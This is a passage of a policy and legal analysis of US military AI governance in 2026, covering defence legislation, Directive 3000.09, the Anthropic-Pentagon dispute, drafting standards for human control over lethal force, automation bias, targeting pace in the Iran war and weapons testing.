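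Section 1535, the provision with the broadest subject matter, creates a committee of senior officials to prepare the Pentagon for advanced AI. The committee's report, due on 31 January 2027, must include a strategy with "ethical, policy, and technical guardrails" to keep appropriate decisions in human hands. Congress gave the committee no staff or money of its own. At the end of June 2026, three months after the deadline for setting it up, Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign that it existed, although the act does not require the Pentagon to announce it. In March, Senator Jim Banks had written to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking for a briefing on the plans. Enforcement of such a provision usually depends on at least one member of Congress continuing to follow up in this way.

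Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop security standards against dangers such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and to apply them to AI contractors through its purchasing rules. Officials must weigh the security benefits against any slowdown in development, which leaves much to their judgment. The same act leaves them little discretion over certain foreign AI products, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, because it bans them.

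### Directive 3000.09 and its overdue revision

The directive's main safeguard is two senior reviews. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve a covered autonomous weapon before formal development begins. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, together with the Vice Chairman, must then approve it before forces use it in operations. Any of these officials may ask the Deputy Secretary for the urgent-need waiver.

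Officers have to follow the directive because the Pentagon has ordered them to, and a programme manager who skips the review risks losing both the programme and the job. But the directive gives a civilian injured by an unreviewed weapon no obvious claim in court.

In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the president told Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. As of early December the Pentagon had not publicly announced a new version, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force, though it could have been changed without an announcement. The defence committees should learn of any change through the briefing that the fiscal 2024 act requires, possibly well before the public does.

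The Pentagon already revised a related document, its doctrine on how the armed forces pick targets, without public disclosure in April 2026. Bloomberg reporters later obtained the text, and their account appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as having a human in the loop, and predicts a move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", while acknowledging serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both descriptions can be accurate, since the doctrine's new chapter is about the future, but an outsider who checked only Directive 3000.09 for changes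 would have missed the shift.

A revision could also weaken the review by narrowing the definitions in the directive's glossary, even if the text on the review stayed the same. The review applies only to weapons that meet those definitions, so fewer weapons would go to the three officials. People disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions.

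### Presidential and Pentagon memoranda

Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum-25 in October 2024. Its official title, given in full in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, refers to both American leadership in AI and "safety, security, and trustworthiness". A companion framework barred some uses of AI by national security agencies and set minimum safeguards for others. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Donald Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinded Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance. The prohibitions had lasted less than two years, and ending them required no vote in Congress. Parts may survive where agencies copied them into their own rules.

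In the Pentagon's AI strategy, issued on 9 January 2026, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and asked the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. The strategy has less legal force than section 1513, which requires officials to take security risks seriously before they decide how fast to move. But those officials work for Hegseth, so Basumallik and colleagues expect that Congress will have to be persistent to get a careful analysis.

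Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. On autonomous weapons, it mainly sets a procedure. After the 90-day update, Hegseth must review Directive 3000.09 every year to keep up with AI's changing capabilities and ensure that the systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum leaves him to decide how much human judgment the updated directive will require. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds the general aim that AI in the field should be robust, steerable and controllable, with clear lines of accountability.

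The memorandum sets stricter rules for suppliers. It bars companies from disabling models that the government has deployed, according to *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026). It also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*.

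Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum's commitments to constitutional rights and privacy are only lip service. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* welcomes the updated policies and the plans to recruit technical staff. EPIC has a point about the drafting, since one of the memorandum's principles forbids using AI for unlawful surveillance, which repeats existing law without adding a new limit.

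The executive can also build the organisations that will use these weapons largely on its own authority. On 30 September Hegseth ordered steps towards creating an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The president can establish such a command and notify Congress within 60 days of doing so, as National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains. The Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, and the special budget powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that the project's leaders had set further deadlines.

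### Contract as a guardrail: the Anthropic dispute

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier AI developer to put its models on classified government networks. It refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the account of the negotiations that Anthropic gave in a later court petition. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy that Anthropic had written for government customers. In September 2025 the Pentagon demanded access to the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then gave up every restriction except those two.

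The talks collapsed in February 2026. On 27 February Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain, and in early March Hegseth formally declared it a supply-chain risk under two separate statutes. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work. These measures go well beyond ending a contract, because they also restrict companies that had no part in the dispute, such as an aircraft manufacturer using Claude on a Pentagon project. Anthropic puts its losses in the billions of dollars, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

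The company sued in two courts and got opposite results. In California, a federal district judge set aside one designation on 27 August. The underlying statute covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the judge held that this did not include a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. She also found that the Pentagon had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) reports that she made her injunction permanent.

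The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains. The company's motive did not matter. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions and did not dispute the California judge's conclusions, because she had applied a different law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that a contractor who openly and honestly enforces restrictions is not the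 kind of risk the statute covers.

The exclusion from defence work therefore stands, although other federal agencies may still use Claude under this ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

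The government's first argument concerns accountability for military policy. Voters choose the president, the Senate confirms the defence secretary, and Congress decides what is lawful, but no one elected Anthropic's executives. If every supplier could add its own prohibitions, a commander might have to follow a dozen different sets of company rules. The government's second argument is that a model trained to refuse some tasks might refuse during an operation, and its maker could change what it refuses in the next version. The majority accepted this reasoning, holding that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic would redesign Claude to block functions that the department considered necessary and authorised by contract.

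Anthropic answers that it had disclosed its terms and that the Pentagon had used Claude under them. Its petition argued that the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also argued that the Pentagon had given it no hearing before the designation and was retaliating for its views on AI safety. A defender of the company can add that "all lawful uses" offers little protection where the law contains few limits. The fiscal 2026 provisions on autonomous weapons require reports, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive.

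The government has the better argument about who should make military policy. A company's usage policy is a poor substitute for legislation, even for people who agree with the policy. But this argument does less to justify the designation, because the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from someone else. The Pentagon's best reply is that other contractors would still have been using Claude in their work, where a refusal could do the same damage. How far that justifies a blanket exclusion depends on how often those contractors use Claude for work that military operations rely on.

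Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also signed a contract with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. The protection such an agreement gives depends on what its limits refer to. A clause that forbids autonomous weapons only where law or department policy requires human control becomes weaker as soon as officials relax the policy, while a clause that forbids a named use is unaffected. A drafter can prevent this weakening by copying the human-control requirement into the contract, or by referring to the directive as it stood on a fixed date.

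Competition weakens even a well-drafted clause. In a sworn declaration in June 2026, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that a government version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had contributed to work in Project Maven's software. The work supported strikes on 2,000 targets with more than 2,000 munitions in 96 hours during the war with Iran.

### The 2026 bills and the next defence act

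Several members of Congress responded by trying to write limits into statute. The Senate bills date from May and June 2026.

| Sponsors | Bill and main approach |
|---|---|
| Coons and Reed | Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act: certification and assurance requirements for AI-enabled autonomous weapons |
| Schiff | Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act: a clear chain of command that answers for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
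| Slotkin | AI Guardrails Act: outright prohibitions on certain military uses |
| Gillibrand | Secure and Accountable Military AI Act: oversight of how the Pentagon deploys, secures and uses AI |
| Kelly | Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act: human judgment over force, supported by design and testing rules |
| Kelly and Cotton | Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act: a study of how AI affects the skills and performance of its operators |
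| Barrett, Beyer and Jacobs | A separate House bill on military AI |

A bill on its own rarely becomes law, so sponsors try to get their text into the NDAA. Coons and Reed came closest, with a Senate Armed Services Committee draft NDAA that largely follows their bill and includes substantial parts of Kelly's, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Republican majority accepted the language, so support for statutory limits extends beyond Democrats. The same draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

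The draft's most important legal effect would be to turn the senior review in Directive 3000.09 into law, so that a Deputy Secretary could no longer abolish it. The draft also covers human supervision, testing and an incident repository, and it would forbid using AI to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. It does not directly mention the directive's waiver, so lawyers could argue about whether the waiver would survive.

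The House text would require less. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its autonomous weapons policy. The new version would have to preserve commanders' responsibility for the use of force and include procedures for identifying who authorised, supervised and ended it. Pentagon officials would decide the rest of the policy.

Turning a policy into a statute makes it harder to update. If Congress writes a testing method into law and engineers find a better one a year later, the Pentagon has to keep using the old one until Congress acts. Basumallik and colleagues suggest letting detailed rules expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to review them. But opponents could then end a safeguard just by blocking its renewal, so expiry dates suit technical procedures better than basic prohibitions.

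None of this text had become law by mid-November. The House passed its version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate committee had approved its own version by 18 to 9 in June, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. A motion to begin debate in the full Senate failed on 14 July. Democrats voted against it, citing the war with Iran and the level of spending rather than AI.

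After the November elections the two chambers still had to agree on a common text and pass it. Senator Tim Kaine expected the NDAA and the Pentagon's funding to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*, which would tie the AI provisions to the funding dispute. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the outcome uncertain, with Democrats preparing to take control of both chambers in January. If this Congress ends without passing the act, every bill in the table lapses and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Most of the Senate sponsors are Democrats and might do better with a majority, although Trump could still veto the result.

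### Europe, Britain and China

Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act excludes systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as ministries, and it ends when the purpose changes. If a company sells the same image-recognition software to an army and a police force, the police version has to comply. The Act's preamble justifies the exclusion on the grounds that national security remains the responsibility of each member state and that international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. Binding limits on a targeting tool must therefore come from national law or a treaty.

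Britain relies on policy. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence stated that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". The phrase is about as open to interpretation as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". In 2024 the ministry added an internal rulebook on dependable AI that sets out how to manage risks and who is responsible for them. Ministers can change both documents without a vote in Parliament.

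China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09 that specifies which officials must approve an autonomous weapon. Its clearest statement is a 2022 paper submitted to the CCW talks, which distinguishes unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout its mission, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, a designer could avoid that classification by adding an off switch. The paper does not bind the Chinese government or its armed forces.

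## Writing a requirement for human control over lethal force

The American and British standards both leave officials to decide how much a person must do before a weapon fires. A drafter who wants to settle that in the text can choose wording that requires an act, such as approving each attack, or a quality, such as judgment or responsibility. The effect of requiring a quality depends on how the drafter defines it.

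Three systems illustrate the differences: a ship's close-in gun in automatic mode, a target-recommendation tool, and a loitering munition that has no data link, so nobody can contact it after launch.

### What each wording would permit

A duty to approve every attack is the simplest to understand and check. It would force the crew to switch off the gun's automatic mode, and a fast missile might then hit the ship before anyone could approve a burst. It would also rule out the munition, unless an officer picked the particular radar before launch. But it would add nothing for the recommendation tool, which proposes people and buildings as targets, because an officer already approves what the tool proposes.

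A requirement that a human supervise the system and be able to stop it would permit the gun but not the munition. For the recommendation tool, it is weaker than an approval rule, because an army could let every proposed strike go ahead unless an officer objected. If the officer were distracted for a minute, every strike proposed in that minute would proceed, whereas none would if each needed her approval.

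"Appropriate levels of human judgment" can accommodate all three systems because Directive 3000.09 does not define the phrase. The officials who conduct the Pentagon's senior reviews decide what it means for each weapon. Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, says in Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* that leaving "appropriate" undefined is a loophole that could make a law meaningless. No single level suits both a ship's gun and a drone searching a city for individuals, as the phrase's defenders can argue, but a standard can vary with the weapon and still state what each level requires. An amendment that Representative Tom Barrett proposed in June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would put the phrase into law for "offensive lethal force." It would also require the Pentagon to adopt policies consistent with the directive,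 so the statute would depend on a document that the Pentagon can rewrite.

The Senate committee tried to set a firmer standard with "ultimate human responsibility", a term from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. It appears in section 1647 of the committee's draft NDAA, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). Just Security reports that the definition has three parts. A commander or operator must be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" an attack, keep it within the law, and understand the setting in which the weapon operates. Because of the "or", an officer who could watch the weapon but not stop it would arguably satisfy the first part.

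Section 1647 also lists features that a weapon should have, including ways to supervise it and to stop an attack. It requires them only "to the maximum extent practicable", and it qualifies several of them with "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer that builds a munition without a data link could argue that supervision is not appropriate to that design, and so use its own design choice to justify the lack of human control.

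But an earlier passage of the same section requires the Pentagon, without either qualification, to ensure that personnel "consistently monitor" AI-enabled autonomous weapons and that operators keep a means of deactivating a system that misbehaves. Government lawyers would rely on the later passage and critics on the earlier one, which leaves the munition's status unclear. The section does require reviewers to confirm that a weapon will finish its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or request further operator input, but it sets no maximum time or area.

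The committee also tried to define "appropriate levels of human judgment" and settled on two levels. Level 1 is for weapons that pose little or no risk to human life if they fail, and Level 2 is for weapons that pose a moderate to high risk. The levels classify weapons by risk rather than by human judgment, and they determine how much testing a weapon needs. The definition places no extra requirements on operators of Level 2 weapons.

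The gun is exempt from most of section 1647 as long as operators supervise it and it fires at objects to stop an urgent or overwhelming attack. The recommendation tool's status is less clear, because the section covers "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons but exempts "systems that are not weapon systems". The House version of the NDAA is clearer because its section 1524, as Just Security quotes it, expressly covers AI "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force.

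Meaningful human control requires that a person have enough understanding, time and power, so it is the only one of these standards that a hurried approval would clearly breach. The gun would probably pass, since it fires at missiles for a short time with its crew standing by. The munition might pass if it searched a small area briefly and no civilians were there. States have not agreed on what counts as "enough". A 2023 House bill on nuclear launch defined meaningful human control as human control over the selection and engagement of targets and over the time, location and manner of use, according to a summary by BillTrack50. That definition lists what a person must control but doesn't explain what such control requires.

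Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require the commander to retain "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force", according to The Debrief's *We Must Act Now*. But the bill would let the Pentagon name one accountable commander for a class of engagements. If that commander may also authorise the class in advance, she could launch a munition without knowing what it will hit.

The *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, a House bill by Barrett, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, would also require a commander or operator to verify any target of an autonomous or AI-enabled system using a secondary source, or data, "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". This requirement would last for five years after enactment. Nobody can verify a target that the munition finds after launch, so the bill would in practice ban the munition during those years unless someone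 had verified the particular target beforehand. After that, only the bill's permanent duties would remain, including "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any decision to use a system lethally. An officer's decision to launch could satisfy that duty, because oversight alone is enough.

| Wording | Ship's gun in automatic mode | Munition without a data link | Target-recommendation tool |
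|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every attack | Forbidden | Forbidden unless an officer chose the target before launch | Allowed, however brief the approval |
| Supervision with power to stop | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed, even if strikes proceed unless someone objects |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Allowed | Allowed if the reviewers accept it | Probably outside the directive |
| Ultimate human responsibility (section 1647) | Mostly exempt | Unclear | Unclear |
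| Meaningful human control | Probably allowed | At most, a brief search of a small area without civilians | Allowed only if the officer has enough time, information and power to refuse |
| House bill's verification duty | Exempt | In practice forbidden for five years | Allowed with a second source |

Both congressional texts reasonably exempt missile defence, because people are too slow to approve each shot. But missile defence systems have a record of fatal errors. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries twice fired on coalition aircraft, killing three crew members. A Pentagon advisory board blamed a chain of failures, including poor aircraft identification, confusing displays, software and the operators' trust in the system. A drafter could keep the exemption from individual approval but still require crews to train for false alarms and to restrict automatic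 mode when friendly aircraft are nearby.

### Why approval can become a formality

An officer who approves a target adds protection only if she would sometimes have refused. Automation bias makes refusal less likely.

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants classified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct and how much confidence its source deserved, and they included a control condition with no suggestion.

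Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The experiment did not assign anyone to training, so it cannot prove that a short course makes operators worse, but it is a reason not to accept such a course as proof of competence. The participants were also ordinary adults answering a survey with no lives at stake, and trained officers in combat may behave differently.

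The design is useful to armed forces whatever the results. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) adapted it to compare people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants judged ten aircraft by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail, and committed to an answer before seeing any suggestion. A headquarters could test its own targeting staff the same way by recording each officer's judgment first, mixing in some wrong suggestions, and counting how often the officer switches from a right answer to a wrong one.

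The bias is harder to correct when the software doesn't show the reasons for its output. Suppose it gives a man a high score as a suspected fighter because his phone once belonged to someone else. An officer who sees the phone's history can spot the mistake. If she sees only the score, she can accept it or investigate the case herself, and accepting it is much quicker.

Time pressure worsens both problems. *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes an operator who has been awake for 18 hours and has seconds to confirm what the machine has already decided. Eric Wesley, a retired US Army general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, write in it that the click "may also become a ritual". Campaigners for meaningful human control could agree with this description, but they conclude that the operator needs more time and information. Wesley and Poynton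 want fewer approvals, and conclude that commanders should exercise their judgment earlier, when they set a weapon's area, duration, targets and conditions for aborting.

The dispute over Israel's Lavender system shows that a "human in the loop" may exercise little control. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, relying on six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had at one stage marked about 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the officers, reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although the army knew that the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. Just Security's summary of the reporting is that operators often treated the system's recommendations as if they were human decisions.

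The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives, and that the system described is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces may attack. It added that analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. Outsiders cannot check either account without the records. But the conduct described in either one would satisfy a rule requiring only that a person approve each target, which is reason enough to write a more specific rule.

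### Targeting pace in the Iran war

The US military's main AI targeting platform is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. It combines intelligence data and helps staff decide what to strike. The military has used it in targeting since at least 2019, when it contributed to the operation that killed Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites reports that forces used Claude through Maven in the war with Iran. The paper argues that the most urgent problem is the spread of modern AI into many more military settings, rather than autonomy itself.

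Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, confirmed that they were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" in the campaign. The United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as its staff could process before Maven. In a sworn declaration about Grok, the Pentagon's AI chief put the total at 2,000 targets in 96 hours. American and Israeli forces struck 17,000 targets over 40 days, a pace that the monitoring group Airwars called "near unprecedented in modern conflict". These figures don't prove that AI caused the pace, as Just Security cautions, but American commanders say AI has let them act faster.

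A simple calculation shows what such a pace could mean for review. The average time available for each reviewer's decision is

time per decision = (reviewers on duty × minutes in the period) ÷ (targets × reviewers who must agree).

If ten reviewers were on duty at all times, they would have 14,400 working minutes a day between them, or 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. If two reviewers had to agree on every target, each would have 7.2 minutes per target. With 2,000 targets spread over 96 hours, the same staffing would allow 28.8 minutes per target, or 14.4 minutes per reviewer if two had to agree.

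The figure of ten staff is an assumption, and the real number may have been much larger. Planners had probably also prepared many of the first day's targets before the war, when they had weeks to study them. That weakens the calculation for fixed sites such as air bases, though intelligence gathered long in advance may be out of date by the day of the strike. The calculation is most informative for targets that staff find and approve during the fighting.

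It also shows why requiring human approval does not by itself limit the pace of targeting. At the 20 seconds per name that +972's sources described, ten reviewers working around the clock could approve 43,200 targets in a day, and the army could still say that a human had approved every one.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) puts the number of dead at 175, most of them young girls. Some commentators speculated that Claude had played a part, but no public finding attributes the strike to an AI error. By July 2026, the Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation. According to the most recent reporting that Just Security cites, commanders had bypassed warnings that the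 intelligence was outdated.

The technology scholar Kevin Baker blames old data and the speed of the system. He argues that the school had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016, and that Maven led staff to it because nobody had updated a database. This is not an official finding, but the kind of failure he describes is a useful test for any proposed safeguard, even if something else happened at Minab.

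The House bill's verification duty would do badly on that test. An officer could comply by checking the target against an outdated entry that an analyst typed into a database years ago, because that entry is a source "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". The rule concerns whether a machine produced the evidence, but whether the evidence is current is more important. An approval rule would do no better, because the officer approving the strike would see the same outdated entry. If the reports about bypassed warnings are right, somebody did notice the problem but lacked the power to stop the attack.

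### The case that AI can reduce civilian harm

If AI makes fewer mistakes than people, any rule that slows its use will allow some mistakes that AI would have avoided. Wesley and Poynton quote John Murray, the former head of the Army's modernisation command, who recalled that the Army could deem a tank gunner ready for battle after he correctly identified 80 percent of the vehicles on flash cards. Experimental algorithms reached about 98.8 percent on recognition tasks. If those rates held in combat, using the algorithm instead of the gunner to identify vehicles would cut errors from 20 in 100 to about one.

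That is a big assumption, because flash cards and algorithm trials are different tests, and in early trials of Maven human analysts did better than the software. Recognising a tank is also easier than deciding whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer, or whether a family is sheltering next door. The comparison is therefore much more persuasive for military vehicles in open country than for people in towns. Wesley and Poynton accept much of this, since they want the strictest requirements for direct human review where systems select human targets or operate in populated areas.

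AI could also protect civilians without choosing targets, as a former member of the Pentagon's civilian protection centre argues in Just Security's *How Iran, Anthropic-DoD Dispute Show the Need for Protective AI*. Software could keep lists of schools and hospitals up to date, estimate how damage to a power station would affect a water supply, and speed up investigations after a strike. The essay finds no dedicated funding for such tools in a Pentagon AI budget of more than $13 billion for fiscal 2026. Most of the possible benefit remains untested because few people have received money to build the tools.

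A drafter can allow for this benefit by treating software that recommends an attack differently from software that warns against one. A recommendation could require full review, while a warning that a building may be a school could automatically suspend the strike until a named officer lifts the suspension. Commanders would object that an enemy could trigger false warnings by putting a school's name on a barracks. The officer's power to lift the suspension answers most of this objection, though a false warning would still cause some delay.

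### What to specify instead of "human"

A requirement can set conditions that make the person approving the use of force likely to catch a mistake. Four candidates are a minimum review time, independent evidence, the power to refuse and a cap on tempo.

A minimum review time is easy to log and audit. Militaries object that some targets must be struck quickly. A mobile missile launcher, for example, may fire and move within minutes, and a fixed delay could allow it to kill people. This objection is persuasive for moving or threatening targets but not for a building that has stood in the same place for years. A rule could therefore impose the minimum on fixed targets and allow a shorter review where a commander records that the target is about to attack or escape. An officer may also let the time pass without examining anything, so time should never be the only condition.

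The House bill defines independent evidence too loosely. An officer could satisfy it by looking again at the satellite image from which the software drew its conclusion, because no AI generated the image. A better clause would require a second source that comes from a different sensor or from a person, does not rely on the first source, and is recent enough to show the target's present use. Commanders can object that nearly all military data will soon pass through AI at some stage, making a test based on "non-AI" sources impossible to apply. That is a reason to define independence by origin and date, as this clause does. They can also object that a second source may not exist when the enemy is jamming communications or has shot down the reconnaissance drones. This objection is harder to meet, and the drafter has to decide whether lack of evidence should stop the attack. It should if the target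 is a building in a town, because the existing duty to do everything feasible to verify a target matters most there.

One provision of the House bill would help to resolve such arguments by requiring the Pentagon to report within a year on how far the new procedures had prevented or delayed uses of force. At present, both sides make claims about the burden of verification largely without evidence.

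The power to refuse means that an officer can reject a proposed target without harming her career. The Senate draft partly provides this by requiring training in questioning and overriding AI outputs, and by letting operators report concerns about a weapon's reliability "without fear of reprisal". Neither provision lets the officer veto a particular strike. Commanders will say that an army cannot work if junior staff may block operations, and that hesitation can kill soldiers who are waiting for support. A drafter can address this objection by letting a superior overrule the refusal, provided that the superior signs the decision and gives a reason. This would preserve discipline and make the superior responsible for ignoring the warning.

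Auditors could check whether officers use this power by looking at how often they refuse. A refusal rate close to zero might mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking. Auditors could tell which by planting known errors among the proposals, as the aircraft experiments did. They should do this in exercises, since a false target in a live system might lead to a real strike.

Armed forces will resist a cap on the pace of strikes more than any other condition. Just Security notes that the US military tends to oppose any limit on the pace or scale of its operations, and the military has serious reasons. Destroying air defences on the first day protects aircrews the next day, and an enemy that knows the daily limit can plan around it. A fixed limit on the number of strikes would also be arbitrary, since 300 attacks on ships at sea may endanger fewer civilians than three in a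 city.

Tying the cap to the number of reviewers avoids most of these problems. A headquarters could approve only as many targets as its reviewers can examine while spending the minimum time on each. If two reviewers each spent 30 minutes on every target, ten people on duty could clear 240 targets a day. Clearing 1,000 would take 42 people on duty, or about 126 working eight-hour shifts. That is a modest addition to a campaign on the scale of the Iran war, and the commander could go faster by adding trained reviewers. The obvious way to evade the rule is to count clerks as reviewers, so it must also specify who qualifies.

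Put together, the conditions might produce a clause like this one for target-recommendation tools:

> Two qualified officers must approve any attack on a target that software has proposed. Each must first examine the underlying evidence and record their own identification of the target before the software displays its classification. They must confirm the target's current use from a separate source no more than [number] days old. Each officer must have at least [number] minutes for this review, unless the commander records that the target is about to attack or escape. Either officer may refuse, and only a named superior who gives written reasons may overrule the refusal. A headquarters may not approve more targets in a day than its qualified officers can review at the minimum time per target.

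The clause would not suit the other two systems. The gun's crew cannot record an identification while a missile is seconds away, so their rule has to govern when they may switch on automatic mode. The munition without a data link can be controlled only before launch, so its rule needs a maximum search time, area and number of attacks, and a list of permitted targets. Wesley and Poynton would accept such limits, although the ICRC's proposals go further.

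The days and minutes are blank because the right numbers depend on the target and the tool. A building's use can change within a week in a city full of displaced people, while a radar station on an uninhabited island may stay the same for years. The right number of minutes depends on how long trained officers need to catch a particular tool's errors, which an army can measure by planting errors in trials before it uses the tool in a war.

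## Testing and legally reviewing systems before use

Giving an officer 30 minutes to check a proposed target helps little if nobody knows what kinds of mistakes the software makes. Tests can reveal those mistakes, and lawyers also need the results because the legality of an autonomous weapon depends partly on how it behaves. The procedure is to define the intended use, review the weapon's legality, test it in realistic conditions, compare the results with a pass mark, and repeat the work after significant changes. Review and testing overlap in practice because a legal opinion written before the tests is provisional.

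### Defining the intended use

Suppose an army wants software that finds tanks in drone video. A usable statement of the software's purpose would name the targets (tracked armoured vehicles), the setting (open farmland, by day, without snow), the camera and altitude, the people who will act on the output, and the tricks the enemy is likely to try. Senator Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would require much of this. Designers would have to build in limits on each system's actions, targets, area, duration and context, and the system could not widen those limits without explicit human authorisation.

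Programme managers have a reason to define a system's intended use narrowly, because software that only has to work on clear days passes more easily. This does no harm as long as commanders must follow the same limits. If a brigade can use software tested on farmland in a snowbound city, its officers can learn little from the test results. The orders for using a system should therefore repeat the limits under which it passed.

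### The Article 36 review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires any state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Because the duty covers acquisition, a government that imports a loitering munition cannot rely solely on the seller's legal opinion.

Reviewers usually ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature. They consider its normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. They can also approve a weapon with conditions, such as use only at sea.

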